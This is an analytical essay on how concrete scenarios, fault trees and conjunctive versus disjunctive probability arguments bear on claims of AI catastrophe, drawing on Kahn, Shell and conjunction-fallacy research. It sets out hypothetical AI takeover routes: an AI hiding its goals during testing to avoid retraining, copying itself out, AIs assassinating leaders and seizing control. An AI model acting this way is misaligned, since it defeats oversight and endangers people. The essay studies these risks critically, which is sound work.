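# Playing out concrete scenarios to judge arguments about AI catastrophe

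## What it means to play out a scenario

A scenario describes a sequence of events leading from a stated starting point to an outcome. Playing one out means working through it step by step, asking each time what happens next and what each actor would do. Military planners, oil companies and nuclear engineers have used versions of this practice. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually begins when a listener asks a question.

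Suppose someone says that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a listener asks how, as a reporter did in September 2026 in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The speaker describes a company that builds a system that does research better than its own staff. Training has given the system a goal nobody at the company intended, and it behaves well during testing because bad behaviour would lead to retraining. The company gives it more work and more access. It copies itself onto outside computers, earns money there and hires people who think it is an ordinary client. By the time anyone understands what is happening, it has weapons and no longer needs humans. The listener asks whether a bank would notice the money, and the speaker suggests another way to get it. They can continue like this for hours without either of them saying what the story needs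 to prove.

### The argument without the story

In outline, the argument has four parts. AI systems become more capable, perhaps reaching superintelligence, where they far outperform the best humans at virtually every mental task. Some pursue goals their developers did not intend (misalignment). Humans then lose the ability to correct or stop them (loss of control). A catastrophe follows.

The step from misalignment to loss of control needs the most explaining. The usual explanation, given by Carlsmith (2021) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, is that an agent that plans in pursuit of an objective will often do better with more power, whatever the objective is. That power could be more money, more computers, or fewer people able to switch it off. Carlsmith points out that a capable system with the wrong goal might try to avoid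 being corrected, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is only hard to clean up.

None of this requires the machine to hate anyone or be conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also points out that capable systems don't necessarily seek power. The preprint treats the argument as a safety engineer might treat a plant, as a series of transitions with barriers between them, and insists that each transition needs its own evidence. A high score on a science test is evidence of capability, but it is very little evidence that the same system could pay for a laboratory, or that governments would fail to react once it had one. The preprint also notes that misalignment is only one possible starting point. A person can do enormous harm with a system that works exactly as that person wants, and competition between companies can weaken safeguards even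 if no machine has a goal of its own.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

"Catastrophe" covers very different endings, and a chain of steps that leads to one may stop well short of another. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three. Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people may be numerous and even rich, but have lost any real influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way of regaining it. People could reach this last ending without a disaster, by handing over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason.

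Claims of human extinction need the most support, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. People live in scattered places, and some depend far less than others on power grids and supermarkets. So someone who has explained how an AI system could wreck the world's institutions still has to explain how everyone who is left would die.

The broader term in this literature is existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes permanent, unintended disempowerment. By contrast, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assume for their analysis that a superintelligence with the means to dominate the world is a catastrophe only if it uses those means to cause one. The same story can therefore end in catastrophe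 under one definition but not the other. A commenter on the forum post *On thinking about AI risks concretely* complains that people sometimes count disempowerment as "doom" and sometimes don't, which makes their probabilities of doom less meaningful than they seem.

Different endings can also have very different probabilities. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and extinction would be about 25% likely. Someone who accepted that guess and gave takeover a 20% chance would give extinction through takeover a 5% chance. Sienicki and Sienicki write this kind of step as p × (1 − Q), where p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity, given that catastrophe, avoids every permanent ending. They add a separate term for permanent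 endings that arrive without a catastrophe, such as slow disempowerment. They put no numbers into the formula. It is useful for stopping a speaker from arguing for p and then presenting it as the probability of a permanent ending, as if Q were zero.

### Three jobs for a scenario

People use scenarios for at least three purposes: to show that an outcome is possible, to help estimate how likely it is, and to test a plan.

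Showing possibility takes one coherent route. Barrett and Baum go further and map a whole family of routes with a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. The failure sits at the top. Below it, an AND gate means that every condition underneath must hold, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Their top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and it needs six conditions together:

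- Superintelligence is achievable through an AI that repeatedly improves itself.
- Somebody builds the first such system.
- Containment fails.
- Human efforts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum attach no probabilities to their tree because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. The tree shows what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur and where someone might step in to prevent it. It does not prove that its conditions can be met. The first condition is a claim about what is possible, and Barrett and Baum report that experts dispute it.

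*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats scenario building and risk estimation as separate activities. Scenario building traces the causal path from hazard to harm, and risk estimation quantifies it. The nuclear industry has done both together since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine can fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI in open-ended surroundings. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scenarios in writing on catastrophic AI risk have become more sophisticated, while the methods for assigning probabilities to them remain limited.

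A scenario used to test a plan only has to be plausible enough to challenge the plan. GO-Science, the British government's foresight office, published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for this purpose. It describes five contrasting futures, each combining six major uncertainties in a different way, and leaves out any policy response so that officials can add their own and see what changes. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts about AI, asks a policy's supporters to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals run into trouble when their supporters try to do this.

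Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at another. A route can be possible but too improbable for a forecaster to consider. A fire drill is worth holding in a building that will probably never burn, and the drill is not evidence of a fire. Reading the British scenarios as forecasts would be a mistake, because they assume that governments do nothing between now and 2030, and real governments will do something. An accurate probability, in turn, may rest on trends or the record of similar events, without a story that an official could rehearse.

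### Could and would

Much of the confusion comes from the wording of the question "How would an AI take over?" In ordinary speech, people use "how would" both to ask for a prediction of the route the system would actually take (the would-question) and to ask for an example of any route that would work (the could-question).

A speaker may have no good answer to what a more capable system would do, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a champion without being able to name the moves. It is much easier to answer what the system could do, because one example is enough, and the best examples use things that people can already do. If the listener doubts that software without a body can get anything done in the physical world, the speaker can point out that software can pay a courier, with no need to bring up nanotechnology. The listener can check this example, and it refutes the claim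 that a program is helpless outside its computer. It shows little beyond that, because moving a parcel is far easier than causing human extinction, and each harder task in the chain needs its own example.

Either the speaker or the listener can derail a conversation about how AI might cause a catastrophe. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes asking "ok, but how exactly?" and typically hearing that the "how" doesn't matter. Somebody proposes a semi-plausible route, such as nanobots, somebody else explains why it would be hard, and the reply is that the objection misses the point. The listener wanted one workable example and got a reason why prediction is hopeless. The reason may be sound, but it doesn't resolve the listener's doubt. Other times, the speaker gives an example and the listener mistakes it for a prediction. Told that an AI system could hold the world's computers to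 ransom, the listener proposes better computer security and considers the matter closed. Better security might well close that route, but whether it lowers the overall danger by much depends on how many other routes there are and what they have in common with that one. Estimating the reduction is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### Chains of steps and lists of routes

A conjunctive argument needs all its steps to hold, while a disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to succeed. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's report as an example of the conjunctive kind and the views of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an example of the disjunctive kind. It adds that both kinds are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is.

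If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It probably won't happen, even though each step is likely. At 50% per step, the chance falls to about 3%. Adding a step can't make the scenario more probable, but the extra detail can make it more convincing. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed story more probable the conjunction fallacy.

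Each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. A 50% chance that a bank would overlook a machine's transactions may seem generous today, but the figure should probably be higher in a world where that machine has already deceived its own developers for a year. Multiplying the probabilities that the steps seem to have today can therefore give a result that is far too low. The product is also the probability of only this one chain, and other chains may lead to the same outcome.

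If ten routes lead to the same outcome, each with a 3% chance, and they are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others, then all ten fail with probability 0.97^10, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. Each route could be a chain of five steps at even odds. A critic who multiplies the odds along one chain and a defender who counts all ten chains can therefore agree on the odds of every step, yet the critic arrives at 3% and the defender at 26%. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* combines the two forms, treating the risk from any one AI project as conjunctive and fairly low, and the risk from all projects over time as disjunctive and higher.

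The 26% figure assumes that the ten routes are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that they all require an AI system that can escape human monitoring, that such a system has a 10% chance of ever existing, and that each route would then have a 30% chance of working. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to just under 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the system never exists and every route fails. The total would be 3% if the ten routes always succeeded or failed together, and 30% if no two could ever both succeed. AI projects have a lot in common. They train systems in similar ways on similar hardware, and the same safety method may work at several companies or fail at all of them.

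Connections between routes can also increase the danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes AI-driven disruptions, each serious only locally, that gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. In that case, an analyst who had judged each route against a healthy society would have set the 3% figures too low and missed the disasters that require two failures at once. These judgments make it easy for a person to reach the answer they started with. They can bring the estimate close to zero by splitting the chain into more steps and setting each probability a little low, or close to certainty by listing more routes and setting each a little high.

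The following cases, from Cold War planning to the public argument of September 2026, apply these distinctions to scenarios that people wrote, played or argued over. For each scenario, the questions are what job its makers or audience gave it and how well it did that job. Several cases also bear on whether a listener who has found the weak step in one chain has learned anything about the conclusion.

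## Scenario planning at RAND and Shell

### Kahn and nuclear war

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He spent much of the 1950s working out how a nuclear war might start, how the two sides would fight it and what would remain afterwards. He had little history to draw on, because Japan had no atomic bombs when the United States dropped two on it in 1945, and no two nuclear powers had ever gone to war with each other. So Kahn wrote scenarios, which he describes as artificial case histories that partly make up for the shortage of real ones in *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded in 1961.

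In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causal processes and decision points. They said a scenario should answer two questions: how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The first resembles the could-question, since one route is enough to answer it. The second tests that route, which is weak if it works only when the other actors do nothing.

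Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) shows how the two questions work together. It arranges conflict between nuclear powers as a ladder of 44 rungs. Suppose two such powers quarrel over a third country. On rung 1 each warns, perhaps without meaning it, that things will get worse unless the other gives way. By rung 5 they are making a show of force, and by rung 9 their troops face each other directly. Rung 12 is a large conventional war. On rung 15, which Kahn called "barely nuclear war", one or a few nuclear weapons go off because of an accident, an officer acting without orders, or a government that wants it to look like one of these. On rung 44 both sides fire everything they have.

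At each rung the other government has a choice. It can answer a show of force with its own, ignore it or offer talks. After the first nuclear explosion it must decide quickly whether to believe the claim that it was an accident. If it does, the crisis may subside. If it doesn't, the two sides may keep climbing, but they can still stop. There are 28 rungs between that explosion and the last rung, so explaining how the first bomb goes off explains very little about how the war would reach the destruction of cities.

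Kahn believed that analysts learn more from studying even a few arbitrarily chosen cases in detail than from studying none. An analyst who stays with abstractions can avoid the details altogether, because no one set of details seems more worth studying than another. Kahn also acknowledged that a scenario dramatises the possibilities it covers but may not help analysts see the ones it leaves out.

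Some of Kahn's critics said that only a paranoid could dream up such plots. He replied that the real world supplied plenty of them and that planners were paid to think about what could go wrong. Others said that scenarios could be remote enough from reality to mislead people. Kahn answered that nobody was using them to predict, that critics should attack particular scenarios rather than the method, and that history keeps producing events most observers would have found implausible. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it gives little reason to believe any particular one. If implausible things often happen, a listener can't refute a scenario just by finding it far-fetched, but most far-fetched scenarios still never happen.

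### Shell before the oil shock

Shell turned to scenarios because its planners had lost faith in their forecasts. Pierre Wack (1985) describes the change firsthand in *Scenarios*. He had worked in Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work, and ran the group's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. Since 1965 Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. Then experimental studies looking ahead to 2000 concluded that oil was about to switch from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, which would make that impossible.

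The first scenarios failed. In France, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, into four futures. These produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set of four for the whole group was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers couldn't use it. They were comfortable with uncertainty and regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but they had geology to guide those decisions. The scenarios gave them no similar basis for judgement.

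So the team studied the actors, in the spirit of Kahn's second question. Iran's reserves would start shrinking after about five years, so Iran would do better by raising prices than by pumping more. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. The team sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and how much income they could spend productively. None had plenty of both, so none had both the means and the motive to supply the extra oil that importers were counting on.

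In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed an interruption of oil supplies in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement, and explored three responses: leave it to private enterprise, have governments intervene, or do nothing and suffer an energy crisis. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil. Wack wrote it for colleagues who already believed this, to show them what else they would have to believe.

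One B scenario, the "three miracles", shows how he did it. For supply to meet demand in 1985, explorers would first have to find very large reserves in every oil province. Shell's own exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance, so the chance of succeeding in three independent provinces would be 0.3³, or under 3%. Second, producing countries would have to happily run down their reserves for their customers' benefit. Third, because no spare capacity would remain, there could be no wars in the region, no natural disasters and no unexpected peaks in demand.

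Wack asked the people who expected no trouble for a step-by-step account of the future, which is usually demanded only of those who predict trouble. Their view depended on several claims all being true, and some of those claims were very weak. The same test works in any dispute where one side assumes that the present will continue and sees no need to explain why. It does not prove that a particular disaster will follow, but it shows that the assumption of continuity also needs an argument.

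By 1973 the team was certain the disruption would come, but not when or how large it would be. It replaced the B family with two "phantom" scenarios, one delaying the shock by five years and the other by fifteen, so that managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early.

### How much the scenarios helped

The shock came with the Arab oil embargo in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the A family of scenarios had predicted. Wack claims that Shell was prepared for the event, if not for its timing. He also reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard. Shell had also briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and the team concluded that they would react only after the shock had happened.

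Wack's other example is from 1981, when rival companies stockpiled oil after the Iran–Iraq war broke out, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. This is closer to a test because it compares Shell with its rivals, but it is a single case, chosen by the man who had directed the scenario work. Reports from outside Shell are more cautious. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says people claim that scenarios helped Shell weather the oil shock better than its competitors. It also cites Arie de Geus, a Shell planning head who studied the history of scenario planning and concluded that its main benefit came from the decision-making after the scenarios were written.

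In a review of the scenario literature, Hughes finds a similar view among researchers, some of whom value what participants learn more than the reliability of the finished scenarios. That may well be right, but it makes success hard to measure, because if the benefit lies in the discussion, a scenario's accuracy doesn't show whether the method worked. A convincing test would compare companies that used scenarios with similar ones that didn't, and would include forgotten exercises as well as the famous one at Shell. The method may also do harm, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments suggest that working through detailed scenarios can inflate people's probability estimates.

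Much of what made Shell's scenarios famous was a correct forecast, which Wack's team reached by working out what oil producers would want to do. Wack says that the A family of scenarios emerged as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team was treating a disruption as inevitable. This fits poorly with the claim in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

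### From uncertainties to narratives

Scenario planning has since settled into a fairly standard method. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) compared existing definitions and found a common core in which scenarios are possible and plausible stories about the future, concern outside forces, and come in sets of meaningful alternatives. To build a set, planners choose a few critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal and could go either way. They combine these into contrasting futures, discard combinations that make no sense, write a narrative for each one left, and test their plans against every narrative.

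GO-Science followed this method for the British government. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, it gave each of five uncertainties about AI two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It checked the outcomes against one another, cut the list to 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, so there are now six: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. A high security score means that AI systems mostly act as intended and that malicious use does limited damage.

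| Scenario | Capability | Security | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Progress slows, and AI disrupts less than people expected |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Progress slows, but freely available models help attackers more than defenders |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, and people keep supervising it |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | AI displaces many office workers, and most of the profits leave Britain |
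| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and conceals its goals |

Officials are supposed to ask how they would meet their objectives in each future and where their plan would fail. They can also work backwards from a future they want and list the actions needed to reach it. In the scenario scrutiny that the AI Futures Project proposes, people instead start with a policy and look for a plausible future where it works.

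The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 parameters and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. Each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes. After feedback from 20 experts, it ended up with five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each.

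The "irrelevant" scenarios that the team left out included futures where anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. The team excluded these because it thought misuse was more useful for policymakers to read about and it wanted to keep the set small, not because it thought they were unlikely. That's a sensible way to choose drills, but it means nobody can estimate the odds of misuse by counting the scenarios that contain it.

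Studying the uncertainties together can reveal interactions that an analyst would miss by studying them one at a time. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that promotes scenario planning for AI policy, gives the example of how soon AI matches human abilities in general and how hard it is to make such a system safe. Most people, considering each question separately, might prefer a slow arrival and an easy safety problem. But if safety turns out to be easy, an early arrival may be better than a late one, because the benefits come sooner. The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly. One study that Convergence Analysis describes had 14 parameters, which yielded more than 15 million possible scenarios. Its researchers used expert forecasts and a computer to reduce them to four.

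### The missing probabilities

GO-Science treats estimates of likelihood as out of scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that lead to it, and thought a ranking would not help. Both were following Shell's example. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, contrasts Wack's team at Shell, which assigned no probabilities, with Ian Wilson's team at General Electric in the same period, which wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities.

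Wack distrusted forecasts because they are usually right, since tomorrow tends to resemble today. People come to rely on them, and then they fail at the turning points that matter most. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Convergence Analysis thinks AI is especially poorly suited to forecasting. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so there is no record of how often humanity comes through it safely. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis, of different AI questions, found that it did better.

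The form of the scenarios gives planners further reasons to refuse to assign them probabilities. A narrative several pages long makes hundreds of claims, so the probability that all of them come true is practically zero, whether or not a broadly similar future is likely. The British scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios, and perhaps to begin as one and turn into another.

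But a minister with a budget has to weigh the futures somehow. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion whatever happens, and prevents £20 billion of damage in a future like Take-Off and nothing in any other. On cost alone, it is worth buying if such a future has more than a 5% chance. The scenarios help the minister see that the decision depends on this figure, but they don't help in judging whether the true chance is above or below it. A measure that pays for itself in every scenario avoids this problem, and planners like to look for such measures. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some futures and fail in others, and that somebody then has to decide which futures are more likely. It presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly because scenarios can show which questions are worth forecasting.

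Planners who refuse to give probabilities still judge likelihood when they discard implausible combinations. Wack's team even used a 30% estimate to discredit the scenario it disliked. A reader given five futures of equal length and no guidance may well treat them as equally likely, which is probably a bad forecast. The arguments against probabilities are strong for whole narratives but much weaker for the broad questions those narratives depend on, such as whether AI systems will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030. An official needs some estimate of that and will have to guess if the planners don't offer one.

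### From a harm to a catastrophe

Millett says that Wilson and Wack also changed what "scenario" meant. Kahn had used the word for a sequence of events leading from the present to the future, but they used it for an alternative future state, regardless of the steps that led there. This is a little unfair to Wack, whose case depended on what each oil producer would do next, but it describes a good deal of later scenario planning well. The change also explains why someone who wants to know how AI would cause a catastrophe may read a whole set of scenarios without finding out.

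In GO-Science's Take-Off, the leading AI system acquired hidden goals during training. Its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race, and the system now controls critical systems. The narrative is fairly detailed up to this point, but the outlook to 2040 that follows is short. In it, GO-Science writes that such systems could use cyberattacks or dangerous science, disrupt infrastructure or persuade powerful people, and that in the most extreme case this could pose an existential threat. GO-Science doesn't explain how a disrupted power grid would lead to the end of humanity. An official testing a hospital policy doesn't need that explanation, so leaving it out doesn't defeat GO-Science's purpose. But it would be a mistake to cite the document as a demonstration that AI could cause extinction.

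The Take-off scenario in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* traces two chains of events step by step. In the first, a terrorist group gets hold of a powerful model without safeguards. The model directs the group to a biological design tool and operates it for them, the group finds a laboratory that makes DNA without screening its orders, and a trained biologist completes the virus. They release it at a major airport. Intelligence agencies using their own AI systems have already picked up suspicious signals. Flights stop in time, a strict lockdown contains the outbreak, and only a few people die. Although every step up to the release succeeds, the attack falls far short of a catastrophe because other people react.

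The second chain, in an ending called "Loss of control", does reach one. By 2030 AI systems run entire organisations, and the people nominally in charge approve whatever the systems recommend. In early 2032 small drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours. Their replacements push for more robot factories, as do surviving leaders whose families have been threatened. Most advanced AI systems turn out to have been waiting until they controlled enough of the economy, the military and the digital infrastructure. Their goals conflict, so they negotiate and build a common successor, which takes over the world. It leaves humans a set of comfortable enclaves with a combined area the size of North America. By 2196 about 220 million people remain. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, this is permanent disempowerment, and extinction would need a further explanation.

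This narrative is better than a list of dangerous capabilities as an answer to whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because a reader can dispute it step by step. It doesn't address whether emergency elections in so many countries would all produce leaders with the same unusual programme, or what armies would do in the weeks after the assassinations. Kahn would have stopped at both points to ask what the other actors could do.

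In the alternative ending, "The cognitive revolution", the world reaches the same point in 2030, with AI systems running the same organisations, but people go on to live in health and abundance because the systems still act broadly in line with human welfare. The endings differ because of the goals the systems acquired years earlier, which the people in the story cannot see, and not because of any decision made in 2030. In late 2027 a small team at the leading company suspects that its models are only pretending to be aligned, and executives dismiss the concern. A rival asks the government to slow development, and officials ignore it. These moments are probably more useful to a policymaker than the drones, since somebody could still have changed the outcome then.

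Neither set can show how often harms like these would grow into catastrophes. The Centre for Future Generations chose its futures for their relevance to policy, so they are not a sample of what might happen. GO-Science's futures leave out any response by the British government, and in the airport attack the response is what keeps the death toll low. To learn whether any attack could get past every such response and kill everyone, an analyst would have to include the responses and follow the chain of events to its end. Researchers at RAND, Kahn's old institution, tried to do this for AI and human extinction in 2025.

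## Experiments on detailed stories and judged probability

### Forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about the coming year. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work, as Kahn and Wack had. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that in 1983 the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations.

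An invasion together with a break in relations can't be more probable than a break, because whenever both happen, a break happens. Yet forecasters asked only about a break gave an average estimate of 0.14%, while those asked about an invasion and a break together gave 0.47%, more than three times as high. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983 with several similar ones. Forecasters at the same congress put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. The gap is smaller, perhaps because anyone who imagines Americans using much less oil already has high prices in mind. Canadian students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2%. Other students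 put the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly at 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the causal link between the events. It is easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are, and they suggested that the answer to the easier question raises the answer to the harder one. In the Poland example, an invasion would have given the United States an obvious reason to break off relations. In another study, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made the error.

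Adding a motive also makes an event seem more probable. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of what the police might conclude. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees" below killing an employee to stop him talking to the police, although the first also covers killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. Stories about AI catastrophe contain many such additions. "The system copies itself to avoid retraining" sounds more believable than "the system copies itself", but it is less probable, because a system might copy itself for some other reason.

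Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. But they warned that using scenarios as the prime instrument for assessing probabilities "can be highly misleading". For example, a lawyer who adds a guess about motive may win over a jury, even though the guess makes the lawyer's account less likely to be true.

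They also worried that people who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This applies to optimists as well. A story in which an AI company's safety plan works may be misleading because it follows one smooth chain of events, while the plan could fail in dozens of ways that nobody would bother to write down.

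### Whether the forecasters made a mistake

The simplest defence critics have offered of people who give such answers is that they misread the question. If a list contains both "A" and "A and B", a reader might reasonably take "A" to mean "A without B". That can't explain the Istanbul results, because no forecaster saw both versions. In another study, Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank the symptoms a patient might have, and on average 91% ranked an unlikely symptom below the same symptom combined with a typical one. Of the 62 doctors asked afterwards, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom would be the patient's only one.

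A forecaster might also have estimated how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded. Tversky and Kahneman tested this reading with a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages. Students who made the error estimated, on average, that 45% of the men in a survey were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. If the first group had answered the second group's question, the two figures should have been about the same. That easier question may still have influenced the first group's answers, as Tversky and Kahneman believed.

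The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has criticised this research for decades, objects to the standard used to call these judgements errors. On one long-established view, probabilities describe how often something happens in a series of cases, so the laws of probability don't govern a judgement about a single event. Gigerenzer (1991) used this view to question whether many supposed errors are errors. He has also argued that people take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible" or "believable", and a story that includes a reason is more believable.

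The word's ambiguity can't fully explain the error, because people also make it when they bet. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can only win if the shorter one also wins. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one.

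Gigerenzer's emphasis on frequencies has a practical use. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about percentages of men in the health survey, 65% of students made the error. When they asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, and how many of the 100 were over 55 and had had one, 25% did. The figure fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A listener can try this on a story about AI by estimating how many of 100 worlds in which someone builds superintelligence have a catastrophe, and then in how many an engineered virus causes it. The numbers will still be guesses, but it's hard to make the second larger than the first.

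Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) offer a more radical defence in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. They argue that the rule the forecasters broke assumes a fixed, shared model of the world, as with a fair die. Outside games of chance, people expect to learn from events, so they measure an event's likelihood by how little it would surprise a person. Four heads in a row may make you suspect the coin, while four heads followed by two tails looks more ordinary, even though a fair coin produces that exact sequence less often. They prove that under this measure a combination of events can be less surprising than one of its parts. In their two experiments, the conjunction effect shrank when they reworded the problems to remove uncertainty about the model, and when people could learn about the mechanism behind a problem.

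This fits the Cold War example well. A break in relations for no apparent reason would have told a forecaster that he had badly misunderstood the Soviet Union, while a break after an invasion would have fitted what he already believed. The defence explains the forecasters' answer, but the answer is still unsafe to use. An insurer covering any break in relations would have to pay whenever an insurer covering only breaks after an invasion did, and in some other cases too, so the broader policy can't be worth less. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe is in the same position as the insurer.

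The Istanbul experiment can't show which group was further from the truth, because no individual forecaster contradicted himself. The story may have pushed its readers' estimates too high, or the other group, asked about a break with no cause attached, may have failed to think of Poland and estimated too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about whether the right figure was 0.14% or 0.47%.

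### The cost of a detail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, drew advice from the Istanbul result in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He points out that knowing about the fallacy wouldn't have been enough for the forecasters to avoid it, since nobody showed them the comparison. They would have had to notice the word "and" and lower their estimates because of it.

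Yudkowsky suggests adding the improbabilities of a claim's parts, where people tend to average them. He measures improbability in bits, each of which halves the probability. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of subjects thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut money for local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky imagines someone giving the cut an even chance (1 bit) and the support 1 chance in 16 (4 bits), which add up to 5 bits, or 1 chance in 32. People seem instead to let the believable half of the claim make up for the unbelievable half. Simply adding the bits is correct only if the two events are independent. A detail that follows almost automatically from what came before lowers the probability very little.

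Yudkowsky also tells readers to consider each detail separately and ask how anyone knows it. In his example, China refuses to join an agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows. A reader could ask how the storyteller knows that the country will be China. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the others merely because they appear in the same story. A reader could ask the same kind of question about almost any paragraph of *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of AI development.

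If the conclusion would follow from any of several countries refusing the agreement, the storyteller can drop China's name, which makes the claim more probable without losing anything that matters. If the conclusion depends on China in particular, the storyteller has to keep the detail and defend it. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that it might have helped the forecasters to think of reasons why the two powers would break off relations. He wants people to lower the probability they give each specific route, and to remember that the general event could happen by any of them.

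### Imagining an outcome

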